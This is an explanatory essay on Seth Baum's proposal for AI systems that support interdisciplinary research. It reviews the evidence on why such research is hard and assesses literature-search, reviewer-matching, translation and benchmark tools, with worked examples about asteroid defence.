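# Artificial Interdisciplinarity: Seth Baum's Proposal for AI That Supports Research on Complex Societal Problems

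## What Baum proposes and why research across disciplines is hard

Artificial interdisciplinarity refers to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help people do interdisciplinary research, which combines concepts, methods or data from two or more academic disciplines to answer a question that none of them can answer alone. Seth Baum coined the term in *Artificial Interdisciplinarity* (2021), an article in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Baum is executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies events that could severely harm humanity worldwide. Such problems span multiple disciplines, as do environmental protection, public health and the governance of new technologies. Baum asks how AI could help the people who work on them.

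Baum distinguishes three stages of artificial interdisciplinarity. The first consists of tools that already existed when Baum wrote, such as search engines, recommendation engines and automated content analysis (software that maps the topics of a body of literature from the words its texts use). The most advanced stage is "strong artificial interdisciplinarity", in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that thinks at least as well as humans at all cognitive tasks, would do the research. Baum warns that AGI may take a long time to develop and could raise major safety and ethical problems. Intermediate-term systems would be more capable than the search tools of 2020 but short of AGI. Baum sees an important role for them because they could contribute a great deal to solving societal problems without the worries that come with AGI.

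The article's newest references date from 2020, and none of them concerns large language models, the AI models trained on vast amounts of text that underlie today's chatbots. In *Artificial Interdisciplinarity*, a summary on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's website, Baum attributes the limits of "current AI" to machine learning's inability to handle causal relationships, hierarchies and open-ended environments. That no longer describes current AI. His account of why interdisciplinary research is hard for people is much less dated, and the case for building any of these systems depends on it.

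### Four difficulties, worked through for an asteroid

Asteroid risk is one of Baum's examples. Astronomers can find an asteroid and calculate its orbit, but a government deciding what to do about it also needs risk analysis, public policy, social science and ethics. Three papers in Baum's *Publications* address questions beyond astronomy. One is about how uncertain the human consequences of a collision are. Another is about whether programmes to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would be worth the violent conflict they might make more likely. The most recent is about how planetary defence in general could avoid adding to the risk of such conflict.

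Suppose a team has to advise on whether to keep nuclear explosives ready for deflection. The first difficulty Baum describes is that disciplines differ in their terminology, their ways of thinking and their views on what makes for good research. An astronomer on the team may use "risk" for the probability that an object hits the Earth, while a risk analyst wants that probability combined with the harm a collision would do. The astronomer estimates the probability from repeated observations and can improve the estimate by making more of them. The political scientist can't observe in the same way whether a stockpile of explosives makes war more likely, and has to argue from past arms races and from how states interpret one another's intentions. This can look like mere opinion to someone used to error bars. The ethicist has to say how much the interests of future people count, and does so without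 any measurements.

The team also has far too much to read, because its question involves orbital mechanics, the physics of impacts, crop failure, arms control and the theory of decisions under uncertainty. Baum argues that no single researcher can master such a broad literature.

At the next stage, peer review, an astronomer can check the team's impact frequencies but has to take the part about war on trust, while a scholar of international security can check the part about war but not the frequencies. Each referee might approve the half they understand, and both might miss a mistake where the halves connect, such as entering a collision probability per century as a probability per year.

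Finally, people do not readily apply what they learn from one interdisciplinary problem to a similar one. Baum attributes this to the psychological "distance" between topics. For example, a large asteroid impact would fill the sky with dust, and a nuclear war would fill it with smoke. Both would cause harvests to fail, so a plan for feeding people without much sunlight would be useful in either case, but a specialist in nuclear war has little everyday reason to read about asteroids. Baum and three colleagues have tried to make such a transfer by hand in a 2022 chapter that draws lessons for AI risk from biotechnology, nuclear weapons, climate change and asteroid impact.

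### Why specialists struggle to share what they know

Work in cognitive science suggests that disciplines are divided by more than vocabulary. Expertise tends to suit a narrow class of problems very well and adapt badly to others. A science's methods, equipment, standards of proof and much of its unspoken know-how also depend on one another. Outsiders therefore struggle to see why practitioners work as they do, and practitioners struggle to change one part of their routine without damaging the rest.

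Nancy Nersessian led a five-year ethnographic study of two systems biology laboratories where this happened repeatedly. Systems biologists build mathematical models of large biochemical networks. Most come from quantitative fields such as engineering, and they need molecular biologists to supply data. One molecular biologist said that measuring a single constant for one enzyme would probably take six months, and that no laboratory can spare anyone for that. Modellers sometimes wanted data from strains that an experimenter knew would not grow. One collaboration failed because the experimenter never clearly understood what the modeller was asking for. The two groups also disagreed about evidence. Modellers were ready to trust a model that predicted well, whereas experimenters worried first about whether its data were good enough.

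A project on Baltic salmon stocks had a related problem. The fisheries scientists wanted to combine everyone's knowledge in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The economists did not see how this would produce a result their own field would recognise, and they contributed only after publishing an analysis that used their usual optimisation models.

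A good explainer, possibly a machine, could fix part of this by restating a modeller's request in terms of the laboratory work involved and its cost. Other gaps would remain even if researchers understood each other perfectly. Ecologists mostly experiment and build models at small scales, while economists often need results for a region or a country, and there is no simple, reliable way to scale up the ecologists' models. Translating between the fields would not produce the model they need, which nobody has yet managed to build. We also cannot tell from a handful of collaborations how common either kind of failure is.

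### The disadvantage in funding

The best quantitative source is Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, which analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme covers basic research in every academic field, and the data included unsuccessful proposals, which most earlier work on the question lacked.

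Applicants to the programme choose from 1,238 research codes and give each chosen code a percentage weight. The codes form a tree in which "Phylogeny and Comparative Analysis" falls under "Evolutionary Biology", which falls under "Biological Sciences". Bromham and colleagues applied an ecological measure of species diversity to this tree. Their score, called interdisciplinary distance, runs from 0 for a proposal in a single field to 1 for an even split between fields as far apart as possible. A project by biologists and artists therefore scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

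They then fitted a regression in which the logarithm of the odds of funding depends on the distance score *d*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.355 − 0.403 *d*

Here *p* is the probability of success, which is about 20.5% when *d* = 0 and about 14.7% when *d* = 1. The most widely spread proposals are more than a quarter less likely to be funded. A similar gap appeared in nearly all research fields, so low success rates in a few fields don't explain it. It also held when Bromham and colleagues controlled for the year, the number of codes, the number of investigators and the type of university.

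The cause of the gap is less clear. Panels may lack reviewers who can judge every part of a proposal, which would be the peer review problem Baum describes. But the study has no independent measure of quality, and Bromham and colleagues leave open the possibility that interdisciplinary proposals are on average less focused or not as good. Collaboration across fields also takes time and may produce fewer of the journal articles that evaluators count. Even if badly matched reviewers explained the whole gap, perfect matching would raise the success rate by about six percentage points for the most interdisciplinary proposals and about three for a proposal with a score of 0.5, and more than three quarters of applications would still fail.

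### Is the obstacle really cognitive?

Baum starts from the limits of human minds. If careers, money and the organisation of universities hinder research across disciplines more than these limits do, better research tools will help less than Baum hopes.

Zagonari's *Interdisciplinary research will never take off* (May 2026) ranks institutional obstacles above intellectual ones and even calls the intellectual ones non-existent. Zagonari searched Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, for articles from 2001 to 2020 with "interdisciplinary" or "interdisciplinarity" in the title or abstract. Their number grew exponentially, by roughly 12% a year for abstracts and 10% for titles. Their share of all articles grew only linearly, and for abstracts it rose from slightly under 0.1% to slightly over 0.2%. Zagonari reasons that anyone who publishes an interdisciplinary paper has solved its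 intellectual problems, and that because the number of such papers is growing fast, something else must be holding down their share.

This does not follow, because a count of published papers leaves out collaborations that collapsed when two people never understood each other. The number of articles of almost any kind also grows exponentially when the literature as a whole does. A slowly rising share of interdisciplinary articles is what one would expect if the work were intellectually hard.

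Zagonari's estimate of the harm to careers is also unreliable. It uses the H-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. From a sample of 10,000 authors, Zagonari calculates that an extra 1% of articles with "interdisciplinary" in their titles is associated with a 7.4% lower average H-index. But the regression behind that figure leaves out changes over time. When Zagonari adds a yearly trend, the coefficient shrinks from −15.3 to −0.9 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.81). Zagonari also expects 10% of articles to have the word in their abstracts by 2030, but the article's trend line rises by 0.008 percentage points a year and would take more than a thousand years to reach 10%. The journal's reviewer, Dillip Swain, approved the article but marked its conclusions as only "partly" supported by the results.

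Zagonari is more convincing on how the promotion rules work. A candidate for a full professorship in Italy needs four articles in top-rated journals for each discipline, and environmental science does not count as a discipline. Someone who spreads the same effort over economics, ecology and ethics may not reach the threshold in any of them, and reading aids do not change that.

Jerry Jacobs, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the divides are as deep as reformers suppose. In *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities*, Jacobs (2013) argues that researchers routinely communicate across fields. Demographers, cancer researchers and engineers all use the same statistical methods for survival times. Among 45 recent papers in the *Journal of Behavioral Finance*, 51% had authors from different fields and 71% cited both economics and psychology. These figures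 show that ideas move between fields, but not whether researchers can combine them. Borrowing a finished method or citing a neighbouring field is much easier than building a joint model, which the biologists and the salmon project failed to do.

Jacobs and Baum agree about the amount of literature. Jacobs thinks specialisation is inevitable because there were close to 30,000 peer-reviewed journals in 2013, and the number was growing by about 3% a year. But Jacobs considers the disciplines a good solution. They largely control hiring and reserve posts for people with a degree in the field, and this protection lets researchers spend years on specialised techniques and risky ideas. Interdisciplinary programmes tend to be shorter-lived (most of those Duke University launched were not renewed after five years), and they shift power from departments to deans and presidents.

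Neither critic refutes Baum's premise, but both give reasons to expect less from it. Cognitive and institutional obstacles are also hard to separate in practice. The economists in the salmon project found the belief network alien, and they also knew their colleagues would not value it. The lower success rate of interdisciplinary grant proposals is an institutional obstacle, but it may arise because reviewers understand only part of what they read.

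If Baum is right, AI could ease all four difficulties to some degree by finding literature and reviewers, explaining one field's terms to another and pointing out similar problems elsewhere. Zagonari's argument implies that AI can at most make interdisciplinary work faster. That would still help, since the extra time is one of the burdens for which universities do not compensate researchers. But the same tools also speed up work within a single discipline, and hiring committees compare candidates with each other, so interdisciplinary researchers will be less disadvantaged only if they gain more from AI than researchers who stay in one field.

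On Jacobs's view, the best opening for AI is the number of possible pairs of specialties, which Jacobs uses as an argument against interdisciplinary reform. Twenty fields with twenty specialties each give 400 specialties and 79,800 possible pairs. No university could set up a centre or hire a professor for more than a small fraction of them. Software that can read in any field could at least look for connections where no institution will ever pay a person to look. It does not need a separate post for each pair, and departments would still decide whom to hire.

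## Finding literature and reviewers across disciplines

A researcher who enters an unfamiliar field has to find its papers, decide which matter, see how they relate and find people who can review the resulting work. Software helped with all of this before large language models (LLMs) existed. On its website, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute names Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar as tools for finding both relevant literature and possible reviewers.

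An academic search engine compares the user's words with titles, abstracts and sometimes full texts, then ranks the matches. The user has to supply the right words, which is hard in someone else's discipline. Suppose the astronomer on the asteroid team wants to know whether a stockpile of nuclear explosives for deflection could alarm other states, and searches for "asteroid deflection war risk". Political scientists call this mechanism the "security dilemma", in which one state's defensive preparations make others feel less safe. The search would miss most of their work, and the astronomer couldn't tell from the results that anything was missing. The astronomer could check by asking a specialist for five or ten essential papers and seeing whether the search returns them.

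Researchers also follow citations from one paper to the next, but this fails when two literatures do not cite each other. The standard example, which is not Baum's, comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 Swanson noticed that papers on fish oil reported thinner blood, less clumping of platelets and less constriction of blood vessels. Papers on Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers, reported that patients had thick blood, clumping platelets and constricted vessels. Together the two literatures implied that fish oil might help these patients, but nobody had said so in print.

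Software can search for this pattern by listing the terms that appear in both literatures. Most shared terms, such as "blood" and "patients", are uninformative, so the user must decide which ones suggest a mechanism. Even a good link is only a hypothesis and has to be tested. A small clinical trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

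### Screening abstracts

A broad search returns far more than anyone can read. Baum's example of a remedy is x-risk.net, a bibliography of research on global catastrophes from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER calls the project TERRA. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024), a chapter first published as a journal article in 2020, explains how it works.

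They searched the Scopus database for phrases such as "human extinction", "global catastrophe" and "doomsday". They compared the results with an older, hand-made bibliography and added phrases that would catch papers the search had missed. Volunteers read titles and abstracts in random order and labelled each paper relevant or irrelevant. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had labelled 10,001 papers, of which 2,313 had been marked relevant by at least one person.

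The team used these labels to train a neural network. The network takes the first 200 words of an abstract, turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its relationship to the other words, and calculates the probability that the paper is relevant. The team trained it on 80% of the labelled papers that had abstracts and tested it on the other 20%. Every month the software repeats the search and emails participants the new papers that the network predicts are relevant. A paper enters the main bibliography only after a person assesses it.

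Users have to choose how high the probability must be. A low threshold raises recall, the percentage of relevant papers that the network catches. It also lowers precision, the percentage of the papers it selects that really are relevant. Shackelford and colleagues offer three settings, and applied them to 2,758 papers that nobody had yet labelled:

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Abstracts left to read | Relevant papers among them (estimate) |
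|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall setting, the reader can skip more than half of the abstracts but misses about one relevant paper in 25. With the low-recall setting, the reader can skip more than 90% of them but misses half of the relevant papers, which is acceptable for a quick introduction to the subject but not for a systematic review.

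The 96% is less reassuring than it looks, because it covers only papers that the keyword search had already found in Scopus, which contains few books. It also measures agreement with the volunteers whose assessments trained the network, and they often disagreed among themselves. Of the 5,961 papers that at least two people assessed, 1,722 had at least one vote for "relevant" but only 628 had two.

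The standard may also differ from the user's. CSER includes papers on the probability that an asteroid kills everyone but excludes papers on the geological evidence of past impacts. That makes sense for a bibliography of existential risk, but the asteroid team needs both.

### Searching in another field's vocabulary

LLMs can supply the terms that a newcomer to a field lacks. *DiscipLink* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system built on GPT-4 for this purpose. The user describes a research topic, and the model picks the relevant disciplines and subfields from a list. For each one, the system instructs the model to act as an expert in that field and give its advice as questions. For a project on AI tools that help older adults learn science, the model's questions included what motivates older adults to learn. Without the instruction, the questions were mostly about AI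 and led back to computer science papers.

The user selects, edits or adds questions. For each question, the model drafts several possible answers, lists the technical terms associated with them and turns those terms into search queries. Any errors in the drafts do limited harm because the system uses the drafts only for their vocabulary and takes the papers from Semantic Scholar. It then groups the papers by theme and highlights the phrases that connect them to the user's question. Papers from groups that the model judges irrelevant go into a separate list that the user can still browse.

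Zheng and colleagues first tested DiscipLink with 12 graduate students, half of them in human-computer interaction. Each student had 30 minutes to compile an outline of relevant papers with DiscipLink, and another 30 minutes to do the same for a different topic with their usual tools. One topic was digital teachers for rural high schools, and the other was augmented reality for recording cultural heritage. Two researchers who did not know which tool a student had used scored the outlines out of 10. The DiscipLink outlines averaged 6.63 for comprehensiveness, compared with 5.83 for the others, and 6.67 for helpfulness, compared with 6.04. Students did not find significantly more papers with DiscipLink than with their usual tools, and the topics in their outlines were no more relevant.

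The students thought the improvement was much larger than the experts did. Their own scores for comprehensiveness rose from 3.08 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale, almost a third of its range, while the experts' scores rose by less than a tenth of their scale's range. Newcomers to a field cannot easily tell what is missing from a well-organised list.

In the second test, seven researchers with more experience, from senior doctoral students to an assistant professor, tried DiscipLink on their own projects. All of them found some of the questions useful. Three disliked questions that were only loosely connected to their project, but two wanted more of them. One of these two said that without reading real psychology papers she would never know why psychologists had chosen a particular model. Several of the students in the first test complained that the system gave them too many questions and papers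 to sort through.

Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, and since 2025 ordinary chatbots have offered research modes that run many searches in a row and write a report with citations. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists exploring new directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate.

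A finished report saves readers much of the sorting, but they can no longer see which disciplines the system searched and change the list, as DiscipLink's users could. Someone who relies on such a report should at least ask for the queries used to produce it, repeat the test with known papers, and open some of the cited papers to check whether they support the sentences that cite them.

### Mapping a field

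Automated content analysis helps researchers see what a literature covers, rather than choose which papers to read. The software finds which words tend to occur together, groups them into concepts, tags each passage with the concepts it contains and draws a map that places related concepts close together. Baum cites a 2016 introduction to the method for ecologists by Nunez-Mir and colleagues, and a 2017 follow-up that uses it to examine whether forestry research addresses social as well as ecological problems. CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* links to a concept map of its own bibliography.

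The user chooses which texts to include, how many concepts to allow and which words to merge or ignore, and each choice can change the map. Mapping across disciplines can introduce two more errors. The map may join literatures that have little to do with each other because they use a word in different senses, as astronomers and risk analysts might use "risk". It may also show a gap where none exists because two fields have different names for the same thing. An empty region could therefore be an opportunity like Swanson's, a difference in vocabulary or a pair of subjects with no connection, and the only way to find out is to read some passages from both sides. Maps also go out of date, and CSER's uses a snapshot from March 2020.

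### Finding reviewers, and replacing them

Baum cites the Toronto Paper Matching System, which Laurent Charlin and Richard Zemel described in 2013, as a way to match manuscripts to reviewers. Reviewers upload papers they have written, and the software scores every pair of reviewer and manuscript by comparing the words in the reviewer's papers with those in the manuscript. An optimisation program then finds the assignment with the highest total score, within limits on how many reviewers each manuscript gets and how many manuscripts each reviewer reads.

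Adding up individual scores works badly for a paper that spans fields. Suppose two thirds of the asteroid team's manuscript is about orbits and impacts and one third is about war. Three astronomers might score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and a scholar of international security 0.4. A program that picks the three reviewers with the highest total would choose the astronomers, leaving nobody qualified to review the part about war. An editor can spot this by checking which sections each reviewer is competent to judge. A better program would score the sections separately and require at least one good match for each, but it still wouldn't assign anyone to check for errors in how the sections fit together.

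An LLM can read the whole manuscript, so it could look for such errors, including a mix-up of centuries and years. The authors or an editor can confirm an error like this in minutes once someone points it out. An LLM's judgment of whether an idea is new or worth pursuing is harder to check. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) asked researchers to rate hypotheses from their own papers, and others proposed by AI, for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the researchers' ratings. Each hypothesis was also close to a single paper that the rater knew well, so it should have been easier to judge than a manuscript that no single expert fully understands.

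Funding panels give some reason to worry too. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) cite evidence from the US National Institutes of Health that proposals written with AI are more likely to win funding but differ less from earlier research. If reviewers reward familiar ideas in fluent prose, an AI reviewer trained on their decisions would probably do the same.

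The pressure to use AI reviewers will grow anyway, because AI increases the number of ideas and papers that need review. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls for new approaches to keep peer review working. For now, an LLM makes most sense as an additional reader instructed to check units, assumptions and consistency between sections. An editor can test it by inserting a few known errors into a manuscript and counting how many the LLM finds.

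### Individual gains and collective effects

Scientists who use AI mostly say it helps them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that most respondents also said AI gave them better access to insights from other disciplines, as Baum had hoped. But about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

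Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its outputs. About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Software that found many more links like Swanson's would add to that backlog without providing any clinical trials to test them. These figures are self-reports from online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users, and Codreanu and colleagues did not assess how good the untested hypotheses were.

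The main evidence about science as a whole comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive nearly five times as many citations. Two other results are less encouraging, but both are easy to misread.

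The first is that AI "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63%. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely random batches of papers were spread. The median batch of AI papers was 4.63% less spread out than the median batch of other papers. This difference between the two groups does not mean that science as a whole now studies 4.63% fewer topics, since AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total.

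The other figure is a 22% fall in "engagement", meaning that papers that cite the same AI paper are that much less likely to cite one another than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers crowd around popular work without building on each other's, but a method that spreads across disciplines would produce the same pattern. A plant biologist and a drug designer may both cite a program that predicts protein structures and have no reason to cite each other. The papers that cite an AI paper also cover a slightly wider range of topics (3.46%) than those that cite a non-AI paper, which fits this explanation.

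The narrowing seems to depend on data availability. Areas with plenty of data attract more AI research, whereas a topic's earlier impact and funding priority make almost no difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields with strong data infrastructure. This matters for complex societal problems because their parts differ greatly in how much data they have. Astronomers have measured the orbits of very many asteroids, but no state has built a nuclear stockpile for planetary defence, so researchers have to infer from other cases how a state's rivals would likely react to one.

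Hao and colleagues cannot fully establish that AI causes the narrowing. Most of their data predates LLMs, although early results from the LLM era suggest the same pattern. They leave out the social sciences and count only papers whose titles or abstracts reveal an AI method, so they miss papers by historians who only used a chatbot to find sources.

Ding and colleagues found a more favourable result in over a million papers published between 2004 and 2024. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which combines novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI models as tools did best at combining existing knowledge in new ways. Some of this may simply be because a biology paper that uses a neural network will probably cite computer science. The two studies are compatible, because many papers can each make an unusual combination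 while clustering around the same data-rich subjects.

Designers of literature tools can address this clustering by favoring disciplines the user hasn't explored. When a DiscipLink user looks at the papers that cite a given work, the system ranks the papers' disciplines by *V* + 1/(*U* + 1). *V* is the average similarity of a discipline's papers to the user's topic, and *U* is the number of papers and questions from that discipline that the user has already collected or searched. An unexplored discipline gets a bonus of 1, and one with four items gets 0.2, so an unexplored discipline can rank first even if its papers look less relevant. Zheng and colleagues did not test this ranking separately, but designers could easily add it to other search tools and compare it with an ordinary ranking by relevance.

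## Interpreting, translating and transferring ideas between disciplines

Researchers who have found the right papers in another field still have to understand them, explain them to colleagues and work out what applies to their own problem. Baum wanted intermediate-term systems to help with these tasks. On the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) website, Baum links each ability to existing AI research: interpreting texts to a project called ScienceIE, translating between disciplines to machine translation, and transferring insight between topics to transfer learning. Baum thought progress might require breakthroughs beyond the AI methods of the time.

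### Interpreting texts

ScienceIE was a 2017 competition, supported by the publisher Elsevier, in which 26 teams built software to extract information from scientific papers. For the task, Augenstein, Das and colleagues (*SemEval 2017 Task 10*, 2017) took 500 paragraphs from journal articles in computer science, materials science and physics. The software had to find the key phrases, label each one as a task, a process or a material, and identify which phrases were synonyms and which named a subtype of something else.

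One of their examples is a paragraph about using conditional random fields for named entity recognition (NER), a subtask of information extraction. The software should label named entity recognition as a task, link "NER" to it as a synonym, and place it under the broader task of information extraction. It should label conditional random fields, a statistical method, as a process.

Augenstein and colleagues scored the software with F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

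F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. The best team that started from plain text scored 0.43 overall, with 0.55 for finding phrases and 0.28 for the relations between them. Many phrases were long, and 31% appeared only once in the training data, so memorising them didn't help. The scoring was also strict, since a phrase with one extra word counted as wrong. People found the work hard too, and several student annotators agreed only moderately with the expert who checked their labels.

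Even a perfect ScienceIE system would have done little for the asteroid team. It could have classed one deflection method as a type of another, but the task had no label for "causes" or "is evidence for". It also linked phrases only within a paragraph, so it could not match a term in astronomy to one in political science. Today's LLMs can summarise a whole paper and answer questions about its assumptions without training on labelled paragraphs, but it is still hard to know when their interpretation is wrong.

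### Translating between disciplines

Baum cites a 2018 method for translating between languages without any examples of translated sentences. The software matches words that appear in similar contexts, as the words for "cat" and "dog" do in most languages. It then translates sentences into the other language and back, adjusting itself until the result resembles the original. This is an attractive model for interdisciplinary research, which has no translated examples to learn from because nobody publishes the same paper once for astronomers and once for political scientists.

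The analogy with translating between languages is limited because two languages usually have words for the same things, while two disciplines may use the same word for different things or have no equivalent concept. Economists often "discount" future benefits because they expect future people to be richer. A philosopher may use the same word to mean giving future people less moral weight, and object to the practice. A translation that keeps the word but omits the reason would make the two appear to agree or disagree when they are discussing different questions.

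Russell (2022) also compares translation between disciplines with translation between languages, and points out that collaborations often benefit only one of the disciplines. Better translation would not change that. The economists in the salmon project would still have wanted a result that their own field valued.

Mirji, Degbotse and colleagues (2026), in *Aïra*, present an AI assistant for teams that already meet. A user records a meeting or supplies a transcript, and four agents process it. Each agent is OpenAI's GPT-4o model with a different set of instructions:

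1. The first agent lists the disciplines represented, the team's goals, and the tools and datasets people mentioned.
2. The second describes how each discipline sees the problem and suggests disciplines that are missing.
3. The third lists disagreements and what each choice would gain or lose, along with decisions, assumptions and next steps.
4. The fourth writes a glossary of terms likely to cause confusion, with related terms from other disciplines.

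The first agent has to finish before the others start, because they use its list of disciplines. The software then combines everything into a plan that the team can edit.

The suggestions about missing disciplines are the most likely to be invented, since the transcript contains nothing from those disciplines. Mirji and colleagues acknowledge this risk and instruct the agent to tie every suggestion to specific sentences. They also give it advice from a second model trained on 50 artificial conversations between neuroscientists and philosophers. This advice suited their pilot, which involved researchers from those two fields, but it may not help much with an asteroid team that lacks an expert on arms control.

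The pilot had 17 participants and tested the process's feasibility, not its effectiveness. Participants said the plans helped with such things as "clarifying unfamiliar terminology", but the pilot did not compare the plans with an ordinary chatbot or good notes. Still, working from a meeting has an advantage over working from papers, because everyone who spoke can check how the plan represents their own discipline. Aïra does not store the transcript after writing the plan, so the team should keep its own copy.

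### Transferring insight

In transfer learning, a model applies what it learned from one task to another. A neural network trained on everyday photographs has already learned to detect edges and textures, so it may need far fewer X-rays to learn to recognise a fracture than a network with no earlier training. If the tasks have too little in common, the earlier training can make the results worse. Engineers can check for this by testing the network on new X-rays.

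People who transfer insight between global risks have no such test. GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* summarises what Baum and colleagues learned from each of the four better-studied risks in their 2022 chapter:

| Risk | What it has in common with AI risk | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | A risky technology with many benefits | How disputes over risky research might play out, as at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA |
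| Nuclear weapons | Potentially vital to major military powers | What a race to build AI could be like |
| Climate change | Partly a product of powerful companies seeking profit | How companies may play down the dangers |
| Asteroids | Extremely severe | Policymakers can learn to take a risk seriously even if it sounds laughable |

They also conclude more generally that the severity of a risk may not be enough to make people act on it. People's incentives and cultural outlook affect how they perceive the risk, perhaps most of all when its size is uncertain. Attempts to reduce it often depend on support from those who stand to lose, and wider social and political conditions shape both the risk and the response.

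Even if another risk shares a feature with AI, its lessons may not apply to AI. Policymakers have been willing to take asteroids seriously, but hardly anyone loses money when astronomers search for them, whereas restrictions on AI could cost companies a great deal. By the chapter's own reasoning about people who stand to lose, the asteroid case is weak evidence that policymakers would restrict AI. The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness, because a finished AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

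An LLM can suggest dozens of such comparisons in a minute. The psychological distance Baum describes between topics is much less of an obstacle for it because it was trained on text about all of them. But a comparison is useful only if someone also looks for the differences that would make it fail.

### How far AI has overtaken Baum's limits

Baum saw limits in machine learning's handling of causal relationships, hierarchies and open-ended environments. These limits resemble criticisms in Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018), which Baum cites. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) lists Marcus's ten objections to deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. According to Marcus, deep learning had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, struggled with open-ended inference and could not inherently distinguish causation from correlation. Marcus also thought it had little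 capacity for transfer, one of the abilities Baum hoped for.

Newer models have overtaken much of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the AI has to discover by playing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which required organising a very long hierarchy of definitions and intermediate results. The model also designed three working electronic devices from scratch, for which it had to predict how each component would affect the others.

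Causal questions about society remain difficult. A better model may reason more carefully about past arms races, but it cannot test its conclusions the way an engineer can test a device.

### Knowing many fields and combining them

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert-level knowledge and reasoning in a wide range of disciplines. When it came out in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Few if any people could match that breadth, and it removes much of the difficulty of mastering a large literature.

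The exam is a weaker test of integration, because a model can answer each question separately. A model could correctly answer one question about orbits and another about deterrence and still combine the two subjects badly in an analysis of asteroid defence.

*IDRBench* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025 and revised in September 2026, tests integration more directly. It contains 335 interdisciplinary papers, each matched with the earlier papers from different disciplines whose ideas it combines. One of the 335 combines work in biology and computer science to make AI diagnoses of children's brain tumours easier to explain. Two annotators had to agree on every case. Shen and colleagues call the annotators experts, but all nine were students, from final-year undergraduates to second-year doctoral students, mostly in engineering and AI.

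The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model classifies a paper as interdisciplinary or not from its title and abstract. In the second, it is given information about two earlier papers and judges whether combining them would make a promising interdisciplinary idea. If it judges the combination promising, it writes an abstract for the new paper. In the third, it is given one of the earlier papers and has to find the other in a list of 30 candidates.

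For the two yes-or-no tasks, the metric is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. Suppose a test has 10 right pairs and 100 wrong ones, and a model approves 20 pairs, including 8 of the right ones. Its precision on right pairs is 40% and its recall is 80%, so its F1 for right pairs is 0.53. Its F1 for wrong pairs is 0.93, so its macro-F1 is 0.73. A model that rejected every pair would be correct more often (91% of the time, compared with 87%), but its macro-F1 would be only 0.48 because it would find none of the right pairs.

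Shen and colleagues use mean reciprocal rank for the ranking task. A model scores 1 if it ranks the correct paper first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. If the correct paper comes first, second and fourth in three lists, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. Ordering 30 papers at random would give about 0.13.

Shen and colleagues describe a study of ten models, though they give results for twelve. In the ranking task, the models scored between 0.45 and 0.66, far better than chance. Their scores for judging pairs depended heavily on how the wrong pairs were made. When the wrong pairs combined random papers from different disciplines, the average macro-F1 without examples in the prompt was 0.62, and the best model scored 0.81. When both papers in a wrong pair came from the same subfield, the average fell to 0.41 and the best score to 0.59. Half the models scored below 0.41, so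 they would have done better by rejecting every pair.

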